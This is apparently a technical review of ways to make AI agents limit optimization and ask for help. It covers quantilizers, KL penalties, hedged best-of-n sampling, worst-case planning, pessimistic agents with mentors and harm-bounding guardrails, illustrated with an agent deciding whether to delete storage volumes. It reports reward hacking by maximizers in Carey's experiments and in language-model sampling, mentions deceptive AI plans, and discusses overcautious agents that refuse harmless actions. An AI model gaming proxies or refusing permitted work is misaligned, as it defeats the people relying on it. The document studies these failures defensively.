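Everitt and colleagues found a related condition that counts bad states instead of adding up costs. Randomizing helps when good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones. Their agent cannot tell which rewards are corrupted, just as the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. Without some restriction on the corruption, no agent can do well. But suppose that only 10 of 1,000 states are corrupted and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that settles at random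 in a state with an observed reward of at least 0.9 then has at most a 10% chance of choosing a corrupted one. A maximizer may always choose a corrupted one, because a false reading can be as high as the scale allows.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a proxy score that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score. The true score subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely.

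For each task, Carey took recordings of people playing, kept the fraction q with the highest proxy scores and trained a network to imitate them. He compared this network with one that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizers in every task. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, but those with larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

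This is nearly the opposite of what the theory suggests, because Video Pinball is the only one of the three where hidden benefits are impossible and the guarantee applies. A lack of data may partly explain this. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper, 901 for Mountain Car and 380 for Video Pinball, so a fraction of 0.01 leaves about 38, 9 and 4 recordings. In Video Pinball, smaller fractions did not clearly raise even the proxy scores, so the networks were probably not reproducing the selected games well. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but give little evidence that it beats imitation.

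### Where the base distribution comes from

A team could take the base distribution for routine server work from its logs, but the logs will seldom contain the agent's exact situation, so the team needs a way to generalise from them. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers training a generative model on human actions, prompting it with the task, sampling about 1/q proposals and using the one with the highest score.

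A similar limit applies when the agent chooses from n samples, although this isn't exactly a quantilizer. The agent can take an action a only if it appears among the samples, and the chance of that is at most nD(a). The average hidden cost is therefore at most nC.

Jermyn doubts that the method gains much over the generative model alone. A prompt for a good person's plan might produce the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. Taking more samples brings in plans from rarer and more capable authors, possibly including a deceptive AI that pretends to be human. The method also takes a lot of computation, since halving q doubles the number of samples. One reader replied that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a maximizer, not safer than the model it samples from, and that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid most of the computation. The reader was more concerned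 that the original distribution might itself be unsafe.

Because the limit is nC, the quality of the base distribution matters a great deal. If a generative model produces ruinous plans ten times as often as the engineers it imitates, the limit on hidden cost is ten times as high as one calculated from the engineers' records.

### Plans with many steps

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step, a sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it would be if people were choosing the actions. With q = 0.1 and five steps, the sequence can be up to 100,000 times as likely.

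Quantilizing each step separately is safe enough if the hidden harm of a task is the sum of separate harms from its steps, because each step's expected harm still increases by a factor of at most 1/q. But factors missing from the model often make the harm depend on a combination of steps. For example, deleting either a volume or its old backup is harmless while the other exists, but deleting both destroys the data. Suppose that engineers delete each in one job out of 100, independently, and so delete both in one job out of 10,000. If both deletions score well, an agent that quantilizes each step with q = 0.1 could delete each in one job out of ten and both in one out of 100, which is 100 times as often as the engineers do and exceeds the 1/q limit of ten times.

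The agent can avoid this by quantilizing over complete plans. With q = 0.1, it would delete both in at most one job out of 1,000. The limit covers the whole task, but it leaves little room for improvement at each step. If the agent instead spread a total factor of ten evenly over 50 steps, it could discard only the worst 4.5% of actions at each one. Quantilizing over complete plans also requires a base distribution of complete plans, and a team's records contain fewer complete plans than single actions.

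### New situations

A quantilizer carries the risks of the ordinary behavior it samples from, even when that behavior has become unsafe. In the earlier example, moving to a hosting company where 5% of staging volumes are also production volumes raises C for deletions from almost nothing to 2.5, and raises the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer to 25. A quantilizer based on normal cleanup work might also have deleted the volume at PocketOS, because deleting a staging volume was normal.

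The team must therefore estimate the average hidden cost from situations like the present one, and in an unfamiliar situation it may have no usable figure for C. The agent should then ask, or use a method that doesn't rely on past behavior being safe. One such method is the pessimistic agent, which plans for the worst model it considers plausible and defers to a mentor.

Demski and Garrabrant raise two further objections. First, reducing q can seem to improve performance steadily until the agent suddenly fails. In the disk-space example, an agent that goes from the top 1% of actions to the top 0.1% gains less than half a point of score, but its chance of taking the ruinous action can rise from 10% to 100%. Testing at larger fractions might never reveal the danger. Second, a quantilizer has no reason to make the agents it builds quantilize too. MIRI's answer to a similar worry is that a quantilizer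 would rarely hand decisions to a maximizer, because that would be a bizarre action in the base distribution. This answer is less convincing now that engineers start AI agents as part of their ordinary work, because a base distribution drawn from that work would include delegation.

### Lost performance

The inequality that makes ruinous actions rare also makes brilliant ones rare. If people find a solution once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer will find it at most once in 10,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that quantilizers and similar agents would lose significant performance because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, and that they would probably not be worth this loss. It adds that most methods for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems. *Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI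 discussion forum, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The objection is strong for research, where users want the agent to find things that people haven't. It is weaker for routine work such as freeing disk space, where a good ordinary action is usually enough. A developer could also let the agent search freely for a diagnosis or a draft and have it quantilize only over the steps that change a live system. This would give up less performance, although a free search could still produce a misleading diagnosis that makes a harmful step score well.

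### KL penalties

Developers of language models commonly limit optimization in another way. They first train a model to predict text, then train it further to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's choices, of the logarithm of new probability divided by old probability. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write the objective as

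average score − KL/λ,

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's old probability by e raised to the power of λ times its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, because it takes each action in the top tenth exactly ten times as often as before. But a policy with no greater KL divergence can be much more dangerous, because KL limits only an average. Suppose that a ruinous action has an old probability of one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. A policy that takes it 20% of the time, or 200,000 times as often as before, and otherwise acts as before has a KL divergence of only about 2.26.

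Whether a model trained with the penalty would do this depends on the scores and on λ. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 2, no action can become more than about seven (e²) times as likely. With λ = 10, the maximum is about 22,000. A quantilizer's limit is 1/q however high an action's score is.

Limiting KL divergence still works much better than limiting total variation distance, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of outcomes, so a limit of 0.1 would let an agent take an action 10% of the time even if the trusted policy never took it. The KL divergence would be infinite in that case, so any limit on it would rule the action out.

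### Learned imitators in novel situations

A KL penalty compares the new policy with a learned imitator, not with the people it imitates. Even if training makes the imitator's predictions close to what people do, a policy close to the imitator may not be close to the people. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample in which people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a small probability because its training data don't rule it out. A policy that copies the imitator exactly then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the people.

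The gap matters most in novel situations. A good Bayesian imitator should be unsure what people would do in situations its data doesn't cover, so it gives some probability to many actions people would never take. An agent that seeks reward can then choose whichever of these actions scores highest. Cohen and colleagues prove that the KL limit may do little to prevent this.

The proof considers an imitator that weighs every computable account of how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Any program that predicts people well can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximizing reward the first time some event happens. Until then, the original and altered programs make the same predictions, so earlier data cannot change their relative weights. If the added instruction is 20 bits long, the altered program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight.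 After the event, an agent can therefore follow a policy with nearly the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at about 20 bits for the rest of its life. An allowance of 0.002 bits per action adds up to 20 bits over 10,000 actions.

The result holds even if the people in the data were perfectly safe. More data helps only by making the simplest unprecedented event more complex to describe, and that complexity grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

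The theorem concerns high reward, not harm, so it is worrying only where nearly maximal reward involves doing something bad. Its ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues trained a real language model, Mixtral, with rewards and a KL penalty. They found that the original model tended not to give simple behaviors very low probability and that the trained agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They consider current systems too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

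A quantilizer that samples from the same imitator can also inherit its mistakes, but it still limits the probability of choosing each plan. If the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer over complete plans will choose it at most once in 10,000 times. If the imitator gives the plan a probability of 1%, however, the quantilizer could choose it every time. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the base policy with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the failure they describe, because the imitator would ask a person about an unfamiliar situation instead of guessing. But the ideal version is also intractable, and nobody has tested a practical one.

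### Hedged sampling

Khalaf and colleagues study methods that limit optimization when a model is used, without retraining it. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the returned answer is more likely to be one whose proxy score is too high, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as selection gets stronger or has exactly one turning point. In the typical harmful case, it rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. They call the peak the hacking threshold. The guaranteed result in the table above has the same shape, with its peak at q = 0.14.

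Because there is only one peak, an algorithm can search for it efficiently. Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, which uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to find the best strength of selection. It can adjust n directly, or it can tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and then picks one at random, giving higher-scoring answers a better chance. It can also tune best-of-Poisson, which varies the number of samples at random around a chosen average. Adjusting only that average brings best-of-Poisson very close to the best policy under a KL penalty, which would take too much computation to calculate directly. In their experiments, hedging gave better true scores than ordinary best-of-n.

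All three methods also keep the limit on hidden harm, because they can only return answers they drew. If the average number of samples is n, no answer becomes more than n times as likely. This is an advantage over training with a KL penalty, which can make a rare answer thousands of times as likely if the penalty is weak enough.

Hedging and quantilization set the strength of selection from different evidence. HedgeTune selects the strength that gives the highest average quality on answers whose true scores are already known. If one answer in 100,000 is ruinous and the team has scored 1,000, the sample will probably contain no ruinous answers, and the measured peak won't reflect them. A limit based on C accounts for ruinous answers wherever they rank, but only if the team's figure for C includes them. A cautious team could calculate both and use the weaker selection. If HedgeTune recommends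 50 samples, but the team accepts an average hidden cost of 5 and can only show that C is below 0.5, the agent should draw no more than ten.

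## Planning for the worst plausible model and asking a mentor

A quantilizer inherits the dangers of the behavior it samples from. An agent that cannot trust past behavior can instead consider several models of its situation and judge each action by the model in which that action does worst. Economists call this rule maxmin. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

min over m in M of E_m[u(a)],

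where M is the set of models it considers and E_m[u(a)] is the expected utility of a if model m is right.

In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if they followed this rule, with some utility function and some set of models. Under one of the axioms, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two uncertain options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since the bad cases for one may be good cases for the other.

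Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a staging volume and has two models of the situation. In the first, production has its own volume and deletion is wrong 0.5% of the time. In the second, staging and production may share a volume and deletion is wrong 10% of the time. If a wrong deletion carries a loss of 50, the expected loss from deleting is 0.25 in the first model and 5 in the second. Asking carries a loss of 1 in both. Under maxmin, the agent compares the worst cases, 5 for deleting and 1 for asking, so it asks. An agent that averaged over the two models and gave the second a probability of 2% would put the expected loss from deleting at about 0.35, and would delete.

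Maxmin ignores the second model's probability. The agent would ask even if that probability were one in a million, so its behavior depends heavily on which models somebody put in the set. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* pairs maxmin with a rule that prefers one option to another only if it is better under every model. That rule cannot rank deleting against asking here, because each is better under one of the two models. If the agent has someone to consult, this conflict is itself a reason to ask.

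### Putting a price on the worst case

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust control and model uncertainty*, brought a softer rule into economics from control engineering. The agent starts with one reference model, q, and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other model, p. The opponent pays a price, θ, for each unit of distance between the two. The distance is the KL divergence, which developers also use to limit how far training moves a language model. Written in terms of losses, the robust cost of an action is

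max over p of {E_p[loss] − θ KL(p‖q)} = θ ln E_q[e^(loss/θ)].

The right-hand side uses only the reference model, so the agent doesn't have to search the alternative models. If deleting has a 0.5% chance of losing 50 under the reference model, the price changes the choice as follows.

| Price θ | Chance of error in the opponent's model | Robust cost of deleting | Cost of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
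| unlimited | 0.5% | 0.25 | 1 | delete |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.32 | 1 | delete |
| 25 | 3.6% | 0.79 | 1 | delete |
| 20 | 5.8% | 1.09 | 1 | ask |
| 10 | 43% | 5.5 | 1 | ask |

The choice changes when θ is about 21. The penalty for asking stays at 1 as θ varies because it is the same in every outcome, assuming the mentor is always right.

The theory treats θ as a measure of how much the decision-maker fears a wrong model, so it doesn't supply a value for θ. A developer could choose one by checking whether the error rates in the second column look believable. The value also has to suit the size of the losses. With θ = 100, a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 has an average cost of 5 but a robust cost of about 471.

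*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to several reference models, each with some scientific or practical motivation, when the agent suspects that none is exactly right. The agent calculates the robust cost under each model and uses the highest. If θ is infinite, this becomes ordinary maxmin, which guards against picking the wrong model from the list but assumes that a right one is on it. A finite θ also guards against every model on the list being wrong. The paper also derives a variant with a different distance, in which the robust cost is the average loss plus its variance divided by 2θ. In the deletion example, this variant switches from deleting to asking at a θ of about 8, so a θ chosen for one distance won't suit the other.

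With KL divergence, the opponent can make an unlikely outcome more likely but cannot introduce an impossible one, because the penalty would be infinite. If the reference model gives a wrong deletion zero probability, the robust loss from deleting is zero at every θ. A margin ratio fails the same way when the known risk is zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace the infinite penalty to the axiom that a decision-maker must be indifferent between two options if every reference model treats them as identical. Dropping the axiom permits distances without this limit. A developer who keeps KL divergence should therefore include a catch-all probability of serious harm in the reference model.

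Info-gap decision theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, needs no probabilities for the alternatives. The agent starts from a best estimate, sets a result that it must achieve, and picks the action that achieves it under the largest error in the estimate. Suppose the estimated error rate is 0.5% and the average loss must stay below 2. Deleting meets this limit up to an error rate of 4%, while asking meets it at any error rate, so the agent asks. If the limit is 0.5, asking never meets it and deleting meets it up to an error rate of 1%, so the stricter requirement makes the agent delete. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician and the theory's most persistent critic, argues that it is a form of maxmin under another name, and that it examines only the neighborhood of an estimate that may be badly wrong. Its defenders answer that it is meant for problems where nobody can name a worst case.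 Sniedovich's second criticism is hard to answer when the model omits a factor, because on a shared volume the true chance of error is 100%, far from the 0.5% estimate.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the agent's own beliefs to decide which models count as plausible. The agent gives every model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until they cover more than a share β of its belief. It then finds the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

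Suppose the agent has four models with probabilities of 90%, 7%, 2% and 1%, and only the third allows for shared volumes. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first two models and may delete the volume. With β = 0.98, it also considers the third, in which deletion could be ruinous.

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its belief in each. It calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

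Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than it would by imitating the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns twice as much. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

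The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event. Either the mentor causes it first, or it doesn't happen. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

For each such event, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until the event happens, this altered model and the true one predict the same observations, so no evidence can lower the altered model's probability relative to the true one's. If β is high enough to keep the altered model among the plausible ones, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks a different action or, if it has none, asks the mentor. Cohen and colleagues later used the same kind of altered model in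 their proof about KL penalties.

The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives the twin. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing that this chance is at most 1% requires a β of at least 0.99999999. Letting the mentor choose many actions at the start helps, because it shifts probability from wrong models to the true one and its twins.

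With β this high, the agent becomes wary of many events. "The first deletion of any volume" is a simple event, so its twin has a fairly high probability. "The first deletion of volume 7" is more specific and its twin is less probable, but an agent pessimistic enough to count such twins among its plausible models would avoid deleting each new volume until the mentor had done so. Some new events are unavoidable, such as the thousandth step of a job. If the twin for that event is among the plausible models, every plan is worth zero at that step and the agent hands the step to the mentor.

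These guarantees assume that the true world is one of the models the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption plausible by including every world a computer could simulate, but no real agent can calculate its beliefs over such a set. They offer the design as an ideal that practical methods might approximate, and they don't prove how quickly the agent's requests to the mentor decline. A working agent considers far fewer models. If all of them put staging and production on separate volumes, even the worst case among them is a harmless deletion, and raising β to 1 changes nothing.

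A practical agent could still use the twin models. For each type of action the agent has never taken, a developer could add a model in which that action is ruinous, without specifying why. The agent would then ask before its first volume deletion, even if nobody had thought of shared storage. But the added model would not make it ask before its hundredth deletion if it had classified the first 99 as the same type of action.

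### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that can reject an agent's proposed actions. They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people when one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. If the committee uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, it can't underestimate the true probability, whereas a vote would fail if the correct member were in the minority.

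The models in a real committee are not equally credible, so the guardrail keeps only those with enough support from the data. It keeps a model if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. With the four models above, α = 0.05 keeps the first two and α = 0.02 keeps the first three. The guardrail then rejects an action if the probability of harm under any remaining model exceeds a set limit.

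The guarantee holds because evidence seldom counts strongly against the truth. For example, the true theory's probability has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below a hundredth of its starting value. In general, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's starting probability, that theory stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest estimate of harm is at least as high as the true one. Unlike the guarantees of selective prediction, this result doesn't require independent cases or an unchanging distribution.

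Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game with ten actions. One of 1,024 hidden rules determined the average reward of each action, and the game exploded if a reward was too high, so actions with higher average rewards were riskier. Each game lasted up to 25 steps. With 1,024 equally likely rules, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case check to an average at the settings where an agent could get anything done.

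Even a guardrail given the true rule allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A guardrail with a large α overestimated harm in most cases, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion. A developer who checks only how often a guardrail overestimates harm could miss this.

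The bound also requires the agent to give the true theory some probability at the start. If the true theory is missing and the cases are independent, the agent comes to believe the theories that best predict the data as a whole. These theories may predict thousands of routine commands well and still be wrong about one rare deletion.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that works without a true model of the world. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each step has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe.

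Most theories of learning add up the results of separate steps, so a small average loss counts as success. Multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step is much stricter, because small risks compound over a long job. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total chance of catastrophe, beyond the mentor's, to approach zero as the job gets longer, along with the share of steps at which the agent asks for help.

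To learn anything from past answers, the agent needs some connection between situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If x and x′ are two situations, then using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

K × (distance between x and x′),

where K is a constant. If K is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, borrowing the old answer adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

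This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, for any agent that asks the mentor on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, there are settings in which the agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a small risk that is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so the agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

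For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with K = 1. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, and in those the agent can only guess. It will choose the wrong action about 450,000 times, with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 each time. The risk per mistake is small because neighboring situations are so similar, but with so many mistakes, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

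The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues limit the complexity of the possible policies in one of two ways. They bound the VC dimension and place some restriction on how concentrated the situations can be, or they bound the Littlestone dimension, a related measure for situations that an adversary chooses. Their algorithm has two parts. One limits mistakes by keeping a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following, asking the mentor at random steps, and lowering the weight of policies that predicted the wrong answer.

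The other part limits how much harm each mistake can do. Before the agent takes an action, it looks for the nearest situation in its stored answers where the mentor chose that action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor. An agent about to delete a volume would compare the case only with earlier ones in which an engineer deleted a volume.

With both parts, the extra chance of catastrophe and the rate of asking approach zero. The agent needs a list of possible policies that includes the mentor's, but it doesn't need to know K, see the probability of catastrophe, or have probabilities for different worlds. Assuming that the list includes the mentor's policy is easier to defend than assuming a complete model of the world, since people can often say what kinds of rule an engineer follows, but it can also be false.

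### Irreversible environments

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds ordinary rewards and lets each action permanently change which situations the agent can reach. Its example is a choice between two unlabelled actions, one leading to heaven forever and the other to hell. Without help, the agent can learn which is which only by taking one of them, and it can't undo that choice.

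Some earlier theories would count an agent in hell as successful, because their only standard is whether it does as well as possible from its current position. The 2025 paper compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so a ruinous first step counts against the agent for the rest of the job.

Plaut and colleagues start from any learning method that works well when it sees every correct answer. They adapt it to see answers only at randomly chosen steps and add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations. They prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe in their sense must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent can fall short by choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situation, or by ending up in worse situations. The asking rule limits both, because they assume that similar situations lead to similar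 consequences. The average shortfall per step then approaches zero without anyone resetting the agent.

The guaranteed rate of asking falls slowly, and much more slowly when a situation has many features. With n features and T steps, the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The following figures use this formula and leave out constants and logarithms.

| Features | Share of steps with a question, in a job of a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
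|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits for difficult cases, so a real agent might ask far less. But with ten features, the guarantee has little practical use. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their rates barely improve on constant asking when there are many features, and suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

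### Too much caution

A worst-case planner becomes less useful as its set of models broadens, because a broad set will include models in which almost any action is a disaster, and perhaps one in which asking is a disaster too. Cohen and Hutter mention an experiment from 2003 in which planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good.

Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. For example, 1,000 safe deletions can't refute a theory in which the next one is fatal. A worst-case planner that keeps this theory in its set will never delete another volume on its own. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might help by demonstrating that an action the agent avoids is harmless.

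When worst-case planning leaves an agent unable to act, it can ask a mentor instead, but this helps only if it asks few enough questions. One practical compromise is to apply worst-case planning only to actions that are hard to reverse and to average over models for the rest. A maintenance agent could then read logs and edit temporary files freely but be very cautious about deleting volumes. The developer would still have to decide which actions are hard to reverse, and an omitted factor can make that judgment wrong too.

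### Wrong and slow mentors

Every guarantee that involves a mentor is relative to that mentor's performance. If a mentor would cause a catastrophe in one job out of ten, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly will too. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon an application that has no such mentor.

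A wrong answer can also do more damage under the familiarity rule than under the simple cost rule, where it affects only one decision. The agent stores the answer and may reuse it in every similar situation without asking again. The pessimistic agent has a comparable weakness. Once the mentor has caused an event, it is no longer unprecedented, so the safety result no longer rules out the agent causing it again. Developers should therefore let people withdraw old answers and have the agent occasionally ask again about situations that look familiar.

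In these theories the mentor chooses the next action, whereas many real agents propose an action and ask for approval. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may not recognise that a sequence of actions is dangerous, even if they would never have taken it themselves. For example, a PocketOS engineer who would have approved the deletion might never have thought of it if the agent had asked what to do next.

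The theories also assume that the mentor answers at once. If an agent asks at about 3% of a million steps, or roughly 32,000 times, and each answer takes two minutes, one engineer would need about six months of full-time work to answer them all. Waiting can also be dangerous. If each wait has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, 32,000 waits have a 27% chance of causing it at least once. The product that the agent maximises should therefore include the risk of harm during waits, and the agent needs something safe to do while it waits.

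### Different situations that look alike

Local generalization fails, as Rejectron does, when two situations look the same to the agent but differ in a factor its model omits. If a shared volume has the same description as one that an engineer once told the agent to delete, the distance between the two cases is zero, so no value of K can make the assumption true. The agent treats the new case as familiar and deletes the shared volume.

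Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder version with medical images. If a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot carry very different risks of cancer, a distance measure based on size alone is misleading, and a better one would place the two far apart. The agent must be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, though it doesn't have to know how to construct the better measure. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, which rules out hidden storage links.

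The method therefore needs a nearly complete description of each situation instead of a complete model of the world. That is some progress, because a description can include a fact, such as the name of the hosting company, without explaining why it matters. But each added feature makes more situations look new. In the table above, going from one feature to two triples the number of questions in a job of a million steps.

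Developers can add some of this information by hand when they know that conditions have changed. For example, a team that moves its agent to another hosting company can mark all the stored answers about deletions as belonging to the old company. The agent will then ask about deletions again, even if the new volumes look familiar.

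## One deletion decision under each method

Suppose a maintenance agent finds a storage volume that no server has used for 32 days. The agent can delete the volume, ask the owner or leave it alone. Asking costs 1, leaving it alone costs 2 in storage fees, and a wrong deletion costs 200. From the usage records, the agent estimates a 0.2% chance that deletion is wrong.

The figures are invented, but commercial tools rely on similar evidence. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, introduced a feature that identifies idle volumes from 14 consecutive days of usage data (AWS, 2024). It later let customers base volume-size advice on 32 days of data, to account for month-end work (AWS, 2026). Another AWS feature can automatically delete volumes that have been unattached for at least 32 days, according to the company's cost-management blog.

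Under the plain cost rule, the agent deletes the volume because the expected loss, 0.002 × 200 = 0.4, is less than the cost of asking, which is 1. It would ask if the risk were above 1/200, or 0.5%. If nobody were available to answer, it would compare deleting the volume with leaving it, and would delete only if the risk were below 1%.

With a margin ratio of 4, the total risk is 1% and the expected loss is 2, so the agent asks. With a ratio of 1, the total risk falls to 0.4% and the expected loss to 0.8, so it deletes. The decision changes at a ratio of 1.5. The agent asks at ratios of 2, 4 and 9, so the team doesn't have to choose between them.

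A catch-all probability has a similar threshold. If an omitted factor always makes deletion wrong, the agent should ask once the probability exceeds about 0.3%. To show that the probability is below this threshold, the team would need about 1,000 past decisions without a surprise.

By the 3/n bound, a team using selective prediction needs about 600 comparable deletions without an error before the agent may delete without asking. If there is one error, the team needs about 950. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has only about a 30% chance of making 600 deletions without an error, so a good agent could easily fail this test.

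Quantilization is a way to choose a clean-up action, not to check whether this particular deletion is safe. Suppose administrators' ordinary clean-up actions have an average hidden cost of 0.1, or one wrong deletion in 2,000 actions. If the team accepts an average hidden cost of 0.5, the 1/q bound requires q to be at least 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. At q = 0.2, the agent draws from the best-scoring fifth of ordinary actions, which may or may not include deleting this volume.

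For worst-case planning, suppose the 0.2% risk is a weighted average over two models. The first has a weight of 98%, and in it the volume is abandoned and deletion has a 0.1% risk. The second has a weight of 2%, and in it another team may still use the volume and the risk is 5%. The worst-case expected loss from deleting is 10, so the agent asks. It would also ask if any other plausible model had a risk above 0.5%. But if the developers exclude models with a weight below 5%, only the first remains and the agent deletes.

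### A yearly audit job

If the agent's world model omits an audit job that attaches the volume every January and reads the previous year's payment records, the agent's estimate is still 0.2%. A 32-day record would include the job's last run on only about 9% of days of the year, and a 14-day record on about 4%.

None of the methods would identify the job. They can only make the agent ask, and an engineer who owns the volume may not know about an audit run by the finance department. The agent should therefore ask whether anything reads the volume, even once a year.

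Worst-case planning is the method most likely to give the agent a relevant reason to ask. A developer who didn't know about audits could still include a model in which something uses the volume so rarely that the records would probably miss it. A yearly job would leave no trace in a 32-day record about 91% of the time, so the lack of activity is only weak evidence against this model, though it would be strong evidence against a weekly job.

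This result comes mostly from the added model, though, rather than from the worst-case rule. If the developer knew that 1% of idle-looking volumes had a yearly user, the estimated risk would be about 1.2%, and the plain cost rule would also make the agent ask. The worst-case rule is useful when nobody knows how common such volumes are.

The guarantee against unprecedented events would not necessarily help, because Cohen and Hutter define an event by the agent's history of observations and actions together with its next action. The first deletion of a volume in the finance account can be such an event if the agent can see which account a volume belongs to. But if an audit has left no trace in the agent's observations, the definition excludes the first deletion of a volume that the audit needs.

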